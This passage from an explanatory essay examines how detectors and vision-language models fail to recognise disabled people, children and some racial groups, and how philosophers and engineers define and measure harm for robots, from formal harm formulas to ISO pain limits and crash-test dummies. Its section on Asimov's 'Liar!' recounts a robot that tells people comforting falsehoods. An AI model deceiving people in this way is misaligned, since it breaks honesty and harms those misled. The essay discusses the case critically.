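| Pedestrian without a mobility aid | 35.3 | 44.1 |
| Walker user, walking | 30.0 | 52.2 |
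| Person pushing an empty wheelchair | 29.4 | 44.2 |
| Cane user | 9.2 | 14.0 |

The detectors scored higher on wheelchair users than on pedestrians without any aid, but they had trained on the same three wheelchairs, in the same parking lot and on the same day. The result suggests that a detector has no inherent difficulty with wheelchairs once its training images contain enough of them. It does not show how well these detectors would have done without that training, or how well a detector would do if it had trained on nuScenes, where wheelchair users count as background.

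Cane users are at the other extreme. Liu and colleagues report two main confusions, between cane users and pedestrians without an aid, and between wheelchair users and walker users. A cane is only a few pixels wide at a distance, and the volunteers gave few other visual cues. They were graduate students, none of whom uses a mobility aid in daily life, and they swapped devices during filming. A healthy student probably walks much the same with a cane as without one. Someone who needs the cane may stoop, limp or lean, which could make them easier to tell apart from other pedestrians or harder to recognise as a pedestrian at all. Volunteers would also be unlikely to push a wheelchair backwards with their feet, as Treviranus's friend does.

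The cane result also depends heavily on which recording session the test images come from. Most of them (4,357 of 5,156) are from the second session, which supplied no training images and contains only three tracked cane users. On a score that combines detection with tracking, every method stayed below 10% for cane users in that session. In the third session, which also supplied more than 13,000 training images, the best methods scored over 60%. The detectors may have done better with volunteers and clothes they had trained on, though the camera position also differed between the two sessions.

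### Confused or missed

A detector can score low on cane users because it mislabels them, even if it detects every one. Suppose it detects all of 100 cane users but labels 80 of them as ordinary pedestrians. Its recall for the category "cane user" is 20%. A traffic light that relied on these labels to give cane users more time to cross would not give those 80 people the extra time.

The scores by category for PMMA and for the hospital robot's five categories mix these two kinds of error. Confusion seems to account for much of the trouble with canes. In the second session, the Faster R-CNN detector reported between 12,000 and 18,000 boxes for cane users, depending on the tracker, when the true number was 7,770. It probably wasn't overlooking people with canes in general, although it may have missed some. DROW comes closer to measuring outright misses because it tests whether a detector finds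 wheelchairs and walkers at all, but it too does so only after training the detector on them.

None of the studies of limb loss described here measures how often a detector misses an amputee. LDPose and ProPose score joints, and AJAHR and ResiHMR reconstruct a body that another program has usually located already. A few of the pose programs find the person and the joints in one step, so their results give some indirect evidence. Before training on ProPose, the largest of these programs produced an acceptable skeleton for 73.8% of the people in the test photographs. The remaining 26.2% includes people it missed and people whose joints it misplaced, and many of them have no missing limbs.

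A detector is probably only slightly more likely to miss someone without a hand or forearm, since the head, trunk and legs still give it plenty to recognise. The risk is probably greater for people without legs, especially if they sit low to the ground, because a missing leg deprives the detector of the same information as a hidden one. This is an inference from results for pedestrians whose legs were hidden.

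The data for a direct test already exist. Du and colleagues drew a box around each of the 398 people in their videos, in every frame where that person appears. Researchers could run an ordinary COCO-trained detector on those frames and count the boxes it fails to match. They could do the same with PMMA by testing the seven detectors before their extra training, with all nine categories merged into "person".

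## People labelled as animals or objects

A system can also detect a person but label them as an animal or object. In the best-known case, in 2015, Jacky Alciné, a programmer in Brooklyn, discovered that Google's new Photos app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". When he complained on Twitter, a senior Google engineer replied within about two hours, asking to examine his data, and later wrote that a fix was in the works, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*. PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) quotes the company as saying it was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

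Google eventually fixed this by removing the label. A spokesperson later confirmed to Wired that the app still blocked "gorilla" and several other primate terms, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. In 2023 the app still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's, according to The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*. Blocking the word prevents the insult, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the software would make the same mistake without the block.

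The cause is also unclear. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* considers unbalanced training images, prejudiced annotators and engineers who did not optimise for fairness as possible causes, and concludes that only an independent audit could identify the cause. Facebook made a similar error in 2021, when it asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates" (Michigan Public, 2021).

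### The closest phrase wins

Researchers can test CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, much more thoroughly than a company's private app. To label a photograph with CLIP, a user supplies a list of phrases, such as "a photo of a child". CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with that of each phrase by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A formula called softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

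probability of a phrase = exp(100 × its similarity) / sum over all phrases of exp(100 × their similarity)

Suppose a photograph of a toddler has a similarity of 0.22 with "animal" and 0.21 with "white woman". If these are the only two phrases, "animal" gets a probability of 73%. If the user adds "child", with a similarity of 0.25, "child" gets 94% and "animal" drops to 5%, although the photograph and the model have not changed. The formula has no "none of these" option, so a high probability means only that a phrase fits better than the others on the list.

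*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, tested the model on 10,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race, gender and age. CLIP assigned each portrait one of 21 labels. Fourteen were for men and women of seven racial groups, and the other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". CLIP gave 4.9% of the portraits one of the four animal labels, and the rate differed widely between groups.

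| Group | Animal label | Crime-related label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

The model also gave an animal label to about 14% of people aged 20 or under. The list had no label for children, so Radford and colleagues added "child" and ran the test again. The next table combines animal and crime-related labels.

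| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

Most of the error for young children therefore came from the list of labels. CLIP had to label a four-year-old as a man, a woman, an animal or some kind of criminal, and often none of these fitted well. Adding "child" to the list helped less with teenagers, presumably because the word describes a 17-year-old poorly.

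The figures by race come from the list without "child", and neither list contained a plain "human" or "person". The 14.4% therefore doesn't show how often CLIP would class Black people as non-human if it had a simple choice between "human" and "animal". The choice of labels is a weaker excuse for the gap between groups, because every group had two labels of its own. A follow-up, *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021), warns that any developer can define a class and "the model will provide some result". If an engineer forgets to list children, or people in wheelchairs, the model will still assign them one of the listed labels.

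### Who is simply "a person"

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, used tens of thousands of FairFace portraits to test whether an AI model ranked "a photo of a person" above more specific phrases, such as "a photo of a Black person". The model ranked the plain phrase higher for 47.9% of White people, but for no more than 5.0% of people who were Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian or Latino. It did so for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women when the other phrases gave a gender. When they gave an age, it did so for 57.9% of people in their thirties, 6.7% of those over 70 and fewer than 1% of children under ten.

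Linguists call this markedness. Speakers use the plain word for the case they treat as normal and add to it for others, as with "lion" and "lioness". *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) found a similar default in three collections of faces, where CLIP matched 51%, 54% and 33% of the White faces more closely to "person" than to "white person".

All of Wolfe and Caliskan's rival phrases contained the word "person", so a child labelled "a person between 3 and 9 years old" is still being called a person. The specific phrase may just be a better description. A robot that searched its camera image for "person" alone would depend on how closely each image matched that word, and the percentages do not show whether images of children match it less closely than images of adults.

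Markedness may also explain why White people received crime-related labels most often in OpenAI's test. When CLIP classified faces by race, it was correct for only 58.3% of White faces, compared with 91.3% of all other faces. If "white man" is a weak match for a White man, "suspicious person" can more easily score higher. Markedness cannot explain the animal labels for Black people, because phrases naming their race nearly always scored higher than "person" alone.

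### Five times as much training data

Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, added "human being" to the seven animal and crime labels and dropped the labels for race and gender. They tested open versions of CLIP on portraits of 597 people, who all had neutral expressions and wore the same grey T-shirt. The models were trained on either 400 million or 2 billion captioned images from the web. With either training set, the models gave the animal labels scores close to zero. The table shows how the larger training set changed the probability of "human being", in percentage points, for two smaller models and one larger one.

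| Group | ViT-B-16 (small) | ViT-B-32 (small) | ViT-L-14 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | +15 | +65 | +50 |
| Asian women | +18 | +33 | +11 |
| Latino men | +54 | +37 | +6 |
| Black men | +31 | +10 | +1 |
| White men | +53 | +13 | −2 |
| Black women | +34 | +8 | −15 |
| Latina women | +55 | +46 | −41 |
| White women | +51 | +3 | −56 |

(One passage in the paper claims a rise for every group, which these figures contradict.)

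In the larger model, the labels that replaced "human being" for White women were mostly "suspicious person" and "criminal". The share of Black men it labelled "criminal" rose from 12% to 77%, and the share of White men rose from 8% to 61%. These labels are insulting. Criminals are human, so a rule against injuring humans covers them, but a programmer might check only for the label "human being" and so leave out everyone the model labels "criminal". A robot might also treat people differently because of these labels. Birhane and colleagues cite an audit by Hundt and colleagues of a robot system that uses CLIP. The audit found negative stereotypes when commands included words such as "criminal" and "doctor".

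The results for "human being" are fragile. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the term with a synonym could reverse them, and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, found that the average score for "human being" fell from 0.186 to 0.094 with the larger training set, the opposite of what happened in the two small models above. It is therefore unclear whether more data makes this label more likely.

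*DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of filtering web images for training, provides better evidence that animal labels became rare. It reports that its best models labelled at most 0.1% of faces in any group as non-human, although they still gave many people crime-related labels.

### Tests of current models

No published study appears to have repeated the animal-label test on the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026. Researchers who test newer models on pictures of people mostly study what the models assume about a person. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight models on real faces of different races, ages and genders, using more than 100,000 combinations of image and question for each model. The main failure was that models guessed a person's job, illness or dangerousness from the face alone. The weakest model did so for 99% of the questions that could not be answered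 from the picture.

The tests on disability have a similar gap. *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions the disability only in the text that accompanies each image and leaves visible signs such as assistive devices to future work. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) examines how programs generate pictures of disabled people, not how they recognise them.

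The evidence on facial differences such as scars, birthmarks and asymmetry comes from users. In Face Equality International's 2024 survey, *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community*, only 25% of those who had used photo-sorting apps said the apps worked every time for their face, and 4% said they never did. One person's app sorted their photographs as if they showed about five different people. These are failures to recognise an individual, and the app in the last example still classified each face as human.

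*Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) is the closest thing to a recent test of the category "human", but it tests for the opposite error, labelling objects as human. It uses pictures of objects that happen to resemble faces, such as electrical outlets. Face detectors rarely found a face in them, but when the answer options described kinds of face, one version of CLIP and two models that answer in words labelled about half the pictures "Human". One of the models that answer in words, Qwen2-VL, also labelled every plain patch of colour "Human" and described a person in each.

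For a robot that has to avoid people, this is the safer mistake, but it makes correct answers harder to interpret. A model that answers "human" for a man with a severe facial difference might have recognised him, or it might answer "human" whenever a question mentions faces. A proper test would need pictures of people with unusual faces and bodies, similar pictures with no person in them, and several wordings of the question. (The models in this study include some that were already a few years old, so newer ones may do better.)

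### When a smaller detector does the seeing

A current multimodal model would probably describe a photograph of a woman on crutches correctly, but that does not protect her from a car whose brakes depend on a smaller, faster detector. The effect of pairing the two models depends largely on how engineers connect them, and there seems to be no public test of such a pair in a car or robot.

In one arrangement, a detector draws boxes and a larger model labels what is inside them. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of a huge collection of web images, similarly used a detector to mark people and other models to assign a perceived gender and race to each box. Anyone the detector missed got no label. In road scenes, the detectors tested by Li and colleagues missed 43.89% of children on average. Even if a second model correctly identified 99.9% of the children in the remaining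 boxes, the system would find only about 56% of all the children (0.5611 × 0.999).

The alternative is to give both models the whole image and let either one trigger the brake. Suppose the larger model missed 10% of children, and its misses were unrelated to the detector's. Both would then miss the same child 4.4% of the time (0.4389 × 0.10). The real figure would probably be higher, because a small or half-hidden child is hard for both to detect. In tests with surveillance images, Radford and colleagues found that CLIP identified the general scene correctly 91.8% of the time, but did little better than chance on small details such as a person standing in the corner. Newer models are much better at describing images, but Waymo considers them too slow to control a moving car, though a slow indoor robot could wait for their answer.

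Engineers can also use the larger model before the car is on the road, to label training images for the detector. The LAION audit trained its gender classifier this way. It had three vision-language models label the images and kept 100,000, mostly ones on which all three agreed. Requiring agreement removes many wrong labels, but it also removes people who are hard for the models to classify. A pedestrian training set built this way would leave out a person whom just one of the three models labelled as an object.

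## Defining "harm"

A robot that recognised every person correctly would still need some idea of what harms them to obey Asimov's First Law. Philosophers have three main definitions of harm. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the temporal account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they were before. On the non-comparative account, it harms them if it puts them in a bad state, such as pain or illness, whatever the alternative was.

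The three definitions usually lead to the same conclusion. If a factory robot breaks a healthy worker's wrist, the worker is in pain, worse off than before, and worse off than if the robot had stopped. Philosophers test the definitions on unusual cases, where the conclusions differ.

### Four test cases

In Asimov's first robot story, which Clarke discusses, the robot Robbie snatches a girl called Gloria out of the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* describes two more cases. In the first, a doctor's treatment slows a disease without stopping it, so the patient keeps getting worse. In the second, a man called Knight, furious with a philosopher, chokes him. Knight has been taking anger management classes, and without them he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. In the last case, which is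 standard in this literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them.

| Case | Usual verdict | Counterfactual | Temporal | Non-comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbie's rescue | no harm overall | no harm | harm | harm, but justified |
| Treatment that slows a disease | no harm | no harm | harm | no harm |
| Choking instead of dismembering | harm | no harm | harm | harm |
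| Keeping the golf clubs | no harm | harm | no harm | no harm |

The temporal account goes wrong in the first two cases because a comparison with the past does not separate the act's effects from those of other causes, such as the tractor or the disease. Immerman points out that medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

The counterfactual account makes the same kind of comparison for a single person. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) states the account formally: an event is harmful overall if the person is better off in the closest possible world where it does not happen. This is the most popular of the three definitions, but it has two well-known problems. One is pre-emption, where a harmful act takes the place of something worse, as in Knight's case. The other is that it counts a failure to help as harm, as with the golf clubs.

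The philosopher Ben Bradley thought these problems serious enough to give up on the concept. He called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and said philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, 2022). He may be right that one word covers several different things. But engineers can't easily avoid the word, because lawmakers use it. The 2021 proposal for the European Union's AI Act contained "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

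Immerman is more hopeful and proposes a different baseline, on which an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This gives the usual verdict in all four cases, but it seems to work less well when the offence is doing nothing. A care robot that never brings a patient's medicine leaves the patient exactly as well off as if it had done nothing. One could set the baseline at what the agent owes the person, but then somebody has to list the robot's duties before anyone can define harm.

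### Harm as a bad state

The non-comparative account also does well on the cases in the table. *Harming as Causing Harm* (Harman 2009) lists the bad states as pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. On this view Robbie does harm Gloria, as a surgeon harms a patient by cutting, but he is justified because he prevents a greater harm. The doctor who slows the disease did not cause it, and so does no harm.

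Harman wanted to explain a kind of case in which both comparisons fail. A woman has a temporary condition, and if she conceives now, her child will be blind. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who can see. The blind child is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, because he would not have existed. Harman thinks the mother still harms him. Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, begins with real lawsuits of this type, in which children seek damages for the burdens that came with being born.

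The account misses some losses. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the example of a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The victim is still rich, so hardly in a bad state. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* counts a person as harmed if they are either worse off or badly off. This covers both the lottery winner and the blind child, but it needs a baseline for "worse off" and a cut-off for "badly off".

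Harman counts a state as bad if it is worse in some way than "the normal healthy state for a member of one's species". So even this non-comparative account compares people with a standard human. By that measure, a person born without arms is in a bad state all their life.

Shiffrin's version depends less on a standard body. She describes lasting harm as a conflict between a person's will and what they experience. Someone without arms who lives as she wants to would not obviously be harmed in this sense. But a robot using this test would have to find out what she wants, which is harder than detecting whether she has arms.

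### Two definitions written for machines

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula that a program can calculate:

h(a, x, y) = sum over y* of P(y* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances and y the outcome. ā is a default action that somebody has chosen as the baseline, and y* is an outcome the default might have led to. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U is how good an outcome is for the person affected. The "max" sets the term to zero whenever the person would have been no better off under the default.

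Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 also has an 80% survival rate, because it cures 80% and kills 20%, but half of those it kills would have lived without it. If the default is "no treatment", the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and that of treatment 1 is zero.

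To make a machine prefer treatment 1, Richens and colleagues multiply the harm by a number λ, the machine's "harm aversion", and subtract the result from the utility. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, choosing a dose slightly lower than the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also prove, under fairly mild conditions, that for any score based on actions and outcomes alone, some change in circumstances will make the best-scoring action needlessly harmful.

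Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, d, in place of a default action. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

1. The outcome's utility is below d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition lets us hold other facts fixed. To test whether choking harmed the philosopher, we remove the choking but keep the fact that nobody dismembered him. He is then unhurt, so the choking caused his injury. In the golf club example, d is Robin's utility without the clubs, so he is not harmed. If he were Batman's caddie and had received new clubs every season, d would be higher and he would be harmed.

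Beckers and colleagues also distinguish harm from "strict harm", which requires that the alternative would not really have turned out worse. Suppose a driverless car is eight seconds from a stationary vehicle. The car's owner, Bob, is entitled to ten seconds' warning before taking over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to crash into the vehicle, the car harmed Bob but not strictly, and the manufacturer can say the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered round the obstacle. If the model includes that third option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition doesn't settle the argument, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about what the options were.

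The two teams have criticised each other's work. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, severe allergy. Under Richens and colleagues' formula, the prescription counts as harmless if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default here should be no treatment.

In their own counterexample, a second golf story, Alice keeps her golf club and Eve then robs Bob, which Eve would not have dared to do if he had been holding the club. For the robbery to count as harm, d must be higher than Bob's utility after it, but then Alice also harmed Bob by not giving him the club as a present.

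Both objections seem fair. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues say that reasonable people can disagree about theirs. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that there is no fact about harm apart from some comparison. *Some Acts Really Harm* disputes this, but a programmer has to choose a default whichever view is right.

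### Tidying away a crutch

Suppose a household robot picks a crutch off the floor and puts it in a cupboard. Ana needs her crutch to walk. Tom no longer needs his, because his broken leg has healed. On an invented scale from 0 to 1, each is at 0.8 while the crutch lies on the floor. When the robot puts it away, Ana drops to 0.3 because she can't reach the door or the bathroom, and Tom rises to 0.85 because he likes a tidy room.

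| Definition | Default | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | leave the crutch | harm of 0.5 | no harm |
| Richens and colleagues | tidy the floor | no harm | no harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | utility of 0.8 | harm | no harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | utility of 0.3 | no harm | no harm |

The second row should worry a manufacturer. Tidying looks like a natural default action because the robot normally does it. But if tidying is the default and the robot tidies, the formula compares 0.3 with 0.3 and yields no harm, even though Ana is still stuck in her chair. The last row could come from a designer who assumes that people with bad legs spend the day sitting down anyway.

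Harman's list doesn't fit the case easily. Ana's leg is the same as before, and she may be in no pain. Harman also counts worsening a bad condition as harm, but the robot has changed what Ana can do rather than the condition of her body.

The robot may also not know whose crutch it is, or that it is a crutch. Suppose it detects only a stick, and one such stick in 100 is a crutch that somebody needs. If the figures for Tom apply to the other 99, the expected benefit of tidying is 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 and the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A robot that maximised average utility would tidy away every stick. With a harm aversion of 10, one of the values Richens and colleagues tried, the balance becomes 0.0495 − 0.005 − 10 × 0.005 = −0.0055, and the robot leaves the sticks alone. A robot that could recognise crutches and ask about them would not have to make this trade-off.

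### Whose body is the baseline?

Now suppose the designers take a typical body as their standard. They set the default utility at 0.8, their figure for an ordinary day for someone who walks unaided, and lower Ana's ordinary day to 0.6 because she needs a crutch. She is then below the default before the robot has done anything.

Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, if a cup of tea would raise Ana to 0.62, a robot that doesn't bring her one has harmed her, but Tom, at 0.8, isn't harmed by going without his. This odd result comes from the 0.6, which records the designers' opinion of Ana's life, and not from an error in the mathematics.

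Harman's list includes disability, so it applies to Ana's leg more directly. A robot that combined the list with the First Law's ban on harm through inaction might treat her leg as something it had to correct, whether or not she wanted that.

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the assumption behind the 0.6. In *Valuing Disability, Causing Disability* (2014), she defends what she calls the "mere-difference" view, that disability does not by itself make people worse off. Disabled people may well be worse off, but on this view the cause is how society treats them. The opposing "bad-difference" view is that disability would make them worse off even in a society that treated them properly.

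A common objection is that, if Barnes is right, it would be permissible to cause disability and wrong to remove it. She answers that causing disability can still be wrong because it interferes with someone's life without justification and because adjusting to a new disability is hard. If changing a trait is wrong, it also doesn't follow that the trait is bad. Most people would object to changing a baby's sexual orientation, and they need not think any orientation is worse than another.

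Kahane and Savulescu, in *Disability and mere difference*, argue that Barnes misconstrues the objection and that finding these implications unacceptable does not beg the question. *Why Inflicting Disability is Wrong* agrees with her that inflicting disability is wrong but argues that her reasons fail in a number of cases. The difficulty of adjusting, for instance, can hardly explain what is wrong with deafening a newborn, who has no earlier way of life to lose. Barnes has replied that Kahane and Savulescu misread her "somewhat radically".

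*What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?* restates the opposing view more cautiously, as the claim that a person is *likely* to be worse off overall with a disability than without one. This claim is harder to refute because it allows for any number of disabled people whose lives go well. For the same reason, it is a poor guide for a robot dealing with one particular person.

Both sides of this dispute can agree that the robot harmed Ana, because it took away her way of getting about. The simplest baseline for such cases is the person's own ordinary day, because it doesn't rank one body against another. But if Ana's crutch was already broken when the robot arrived, her ordinary day is 0.3, and by this measure a robot that leaves the crutch broken does her no harm. To count this as harm, designers would have to use the day she *ought* to be able to have as the baseline, which means deciding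 what she is owed.

### Harm that leaves no mark

A lie can harm someone without physical contact. In Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a robot called Herbie can read minds. Clarke explains that the robot interprets the First Law as requiring it to tell people what they want to hear, because the truth would hurt them. Herbie tells the psychologist Susan Calvin that a colleague she secretly loves also loves her. The colleague is actually about to marry someone else, and Calvin is humiliated when she finds out.

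Just after the lie, Calvin is happier than she was before and happier than the truth would have made her, so she is unharmed on both the temporal and counterfactual accounts. A week later she is harmed on both, because the lie has added humiliation to a disappointment she would have had anyway. So a comparison needs a time span as well as a baseline, and a robot that looked only a few minutes ahead would approve of Herbie's lie. The mental discomfort on Harman's list also comes only later.

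A camera would have recorded no injury at any stage, and at first it would probably have recorded a smile, one of the signs of happiness that Hibbard wanted machines to learn. Losing a crutch is nearly as hard to see. Until Ana tries to get up from her armchair, she looks the same whether the crutch is beside her or in the cupboard.

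## How machines measure and recognise harm

A machine cannot assess Ana's day as a philosopher might, so engineers give it something easier to measure. For a robot arm, they measure the force of contact, and in a crash test, the effects on a dummy's head and chest. Some programs estimate pain from a face, and others assess a description of a scene for harm. Any of these methods can go wrong because it measures the wrong quantity, uses data from the wrong bodies, or defines harm too narrowly.

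### Where contact begins to hurt

Collaborative robots, or cobots, often work beside people without a fence, so their makers have to plan for collisions. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, distinguishes contact that clamps a body part, such as a hand, from contact that only pushes a person who can move away. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published limits for both kinds of contact in ISO/TS 15066.

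The limits cover both force and pressure, because the same force can have very different effects depending on the area it acts on. A push of 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram suitcase, exerts an average pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 200 newtons per square centimetre through a corner of half a square centimetre.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, paid for the work and summarises it in *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. Researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy volunteers at 29 places on the body, steadily increasing the force until the volunteer pressed a button to signal pain. The table gives the peak pressures in newtons per square centimetre, with the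 limits ISO adopted.

| | Chewing muscle | Pad of the index finger |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of volunteers felt pain by | 34 | 84 |
| Half felt pain by | 66 | 185 |
| Limit in ISO/TS 15066 | 110 | 270 |
| Nine tenths felt pain by | 182 | 341 |

ISO set its pressure limits at the 75th percentile of volunteers' pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. These thresholds mark the first hint of pain, and 12,047 measurements produced only 16 bruises. But each measurement stopped at the volunteer's own threshold, so the bruise count doesn't show what happens when a robot presses harder than that. For someone at the sensitive end of the range, the limit for the chewing muscle is more than three times the pressure at which pain began.

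The volunteers were aged 18 to 66. Fifty-seven were men and 40 were metal workers, and both groups had higher pain thresholds than the other volunteers. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) calls the group representative, which may be true of German factory workers. But the insurers' own project summary warns that the results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

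The force limits for blunt contact had a weaker basis. Slides from Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a research institute in Magdeburg that ran its own volunteer tests, separated verified values from unverified ones taken from the literature. Other teams have since added data, though not always from more varied volunteers. Park and colleagues (2019) repeated part of the Mainz experiment with 90 volunteers, all men. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes a Korean clinical trial that measured the forces at which impacts, rather than clamping, begin to hurt.

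Pain is a sensible measure for healthy adults because it normally starts well before injury. But someone with brittle bones or a bleeding disorder could be injured before feeling pain, and a person with nerve damage from diabetes may feel no pain. Experiments that ask volunteers to press a button when it hurts also exclude infants and many people with dementia, who can't report their pain.

### What the robot standards leave out

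ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in February 2025 and withdrew the 2011 edition. The new edition includes material from ISO/TS 15066, as The Robot Report explains, and its second part now contains the contact limits. ISO still describes ISO/TS 15066 as a complement to the new standard.

ISO 10218 has no lower limits for children or frail people, and it excludes the places where they would encounter robots. The standard does not apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access, or to lifting or carrying people. It also excludes medical uses, personal healthcare, and prosthetics and other aids for people with physical disabilities. Personal care robots have a separate standard, ISO 13482, first published in 2014.

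These exclusions make it reasonable that the Mainz team tested no children. They also mean that a company putting a cobot in a café or a nursing home can't cite the factory limits as proof that it is safe there. But the exclusions concern who has access to the robot, and factories also employ people with osteoporosis and diabetes. The standard covers these workers even though the data behind its limits don't include them. This gap in the data is the main error, but for people whose injuries don't begin with pain, using pain as the measure is also an error.

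### The average man in the crash test

Crash testers measure harm using occupant dummies full of sensors, whereas a pedestrian dummy in a braking test mainly has to be detected. General Motors developed the best-known occupant dummy, Hybrid III, in the 1970s. It represents an average American man, about 1.75 metres tall and 78 kilograms.

For the head, testers calculate the head injury criterion, or HIC. If the head slows down at a constant rate, the formula is simple:

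HIC = T × a^2.5

T is the duration in seconds and a is the deceleration in multiples of gravity. In a real crash the deceleration varies, so testers average it over whichever short interval gives the highest result. A head that slows at 60 times gravity for 15 milliseconds scores 0.015 × 60^2.5, or 418. At 75 times gravity it scores 731, which is above the American limit of 700.

An injury curve turns a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) score into a probability of injury. Researchers fit such curves to tests on donated bodies, comparing the forces with the fractures they caused. On the curve used in American crash ratings, an HIC of 700 corresponds to about an 11% chance of serious head injury.

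American airbags of the 1980s and 1990s passed tests of this kind and still killed people. The federal rule required cars to protect an unbelted dummy of average male size in a crash into a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour. An airbag has to inflate very quickly and forcefully to stop a man of that weight in time. A short driver sits closer to the steering wheel, and a baby in a rear-facing seat has its head almost against the passenger airbag. By 2008, the road safety regulator NHTSA had attributed more than 290 deaths to airbags inflating in low-speed crashes. Most of the people killed were unbelted or wrongly restrained, and many were children. Nearly 90% of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

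The mistake was the choice of test dummies. Testers would probably have found the danger using HIC and the neck and chest measures if they had put a small dummy close to the airbag. In 2000 NHTSA added tests with dummies representing a small woman and children, and in 2003 carmakers began phasing in airbags that passed them. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags saved more than 50,000 lives in the United States between 1987 and 2017. Better test dummies would have kept most of that benefit and prevented many of the deaths that airbags caused.

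The usual female crash-test dummy is largely a scaled-down male one. At about 1.5 metres tall and 49 kilograms, it represents one of the smallest women rather than an average one. Bose, Segui-Gomez and Crandall (2011) found that belted women had 47% higher odds of severe injury than belted men in comparable crashes. Brumbelow and Jermakian, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reply that much of the gap comes from the cars women drive and the kinds of crash they are in. After allowing for this, they still found more leg injuries among women. In November 2025 the US Department of Transportation presented the design of a new dummy modelled on women's bodies, which will make a difference once crash tests require it.

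### Reading pain from a face

When someone can't report pain, a nurse looks at their face. Programs that do the same often use the Prkachin and Solomon score, which adds up four groups of facial movements:

pain score = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Only the stronger movement in each pair of brackets counts. The first three terms run from 0 to 5 and the last is 0 or 1, so the maximum score is 16. A face with values of 3, 4, 2 and 1 scores 10.

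The standard training videos for pain recognition show adults with shoulder injuries moving the painful arm, and the public version contains only 25 people. A program trained on them usually starts by locating facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth, much as pose estimation locates joints. If it misplaces the landmarks, it will also measure the facial movements incorrectly.

Taati and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of software on older adults with and without dementia and found that it located facial landmarks less accurately in those with dementia. People with dementia are among those who most need it, since severe dementia can leave a person unable to say that something hurts.

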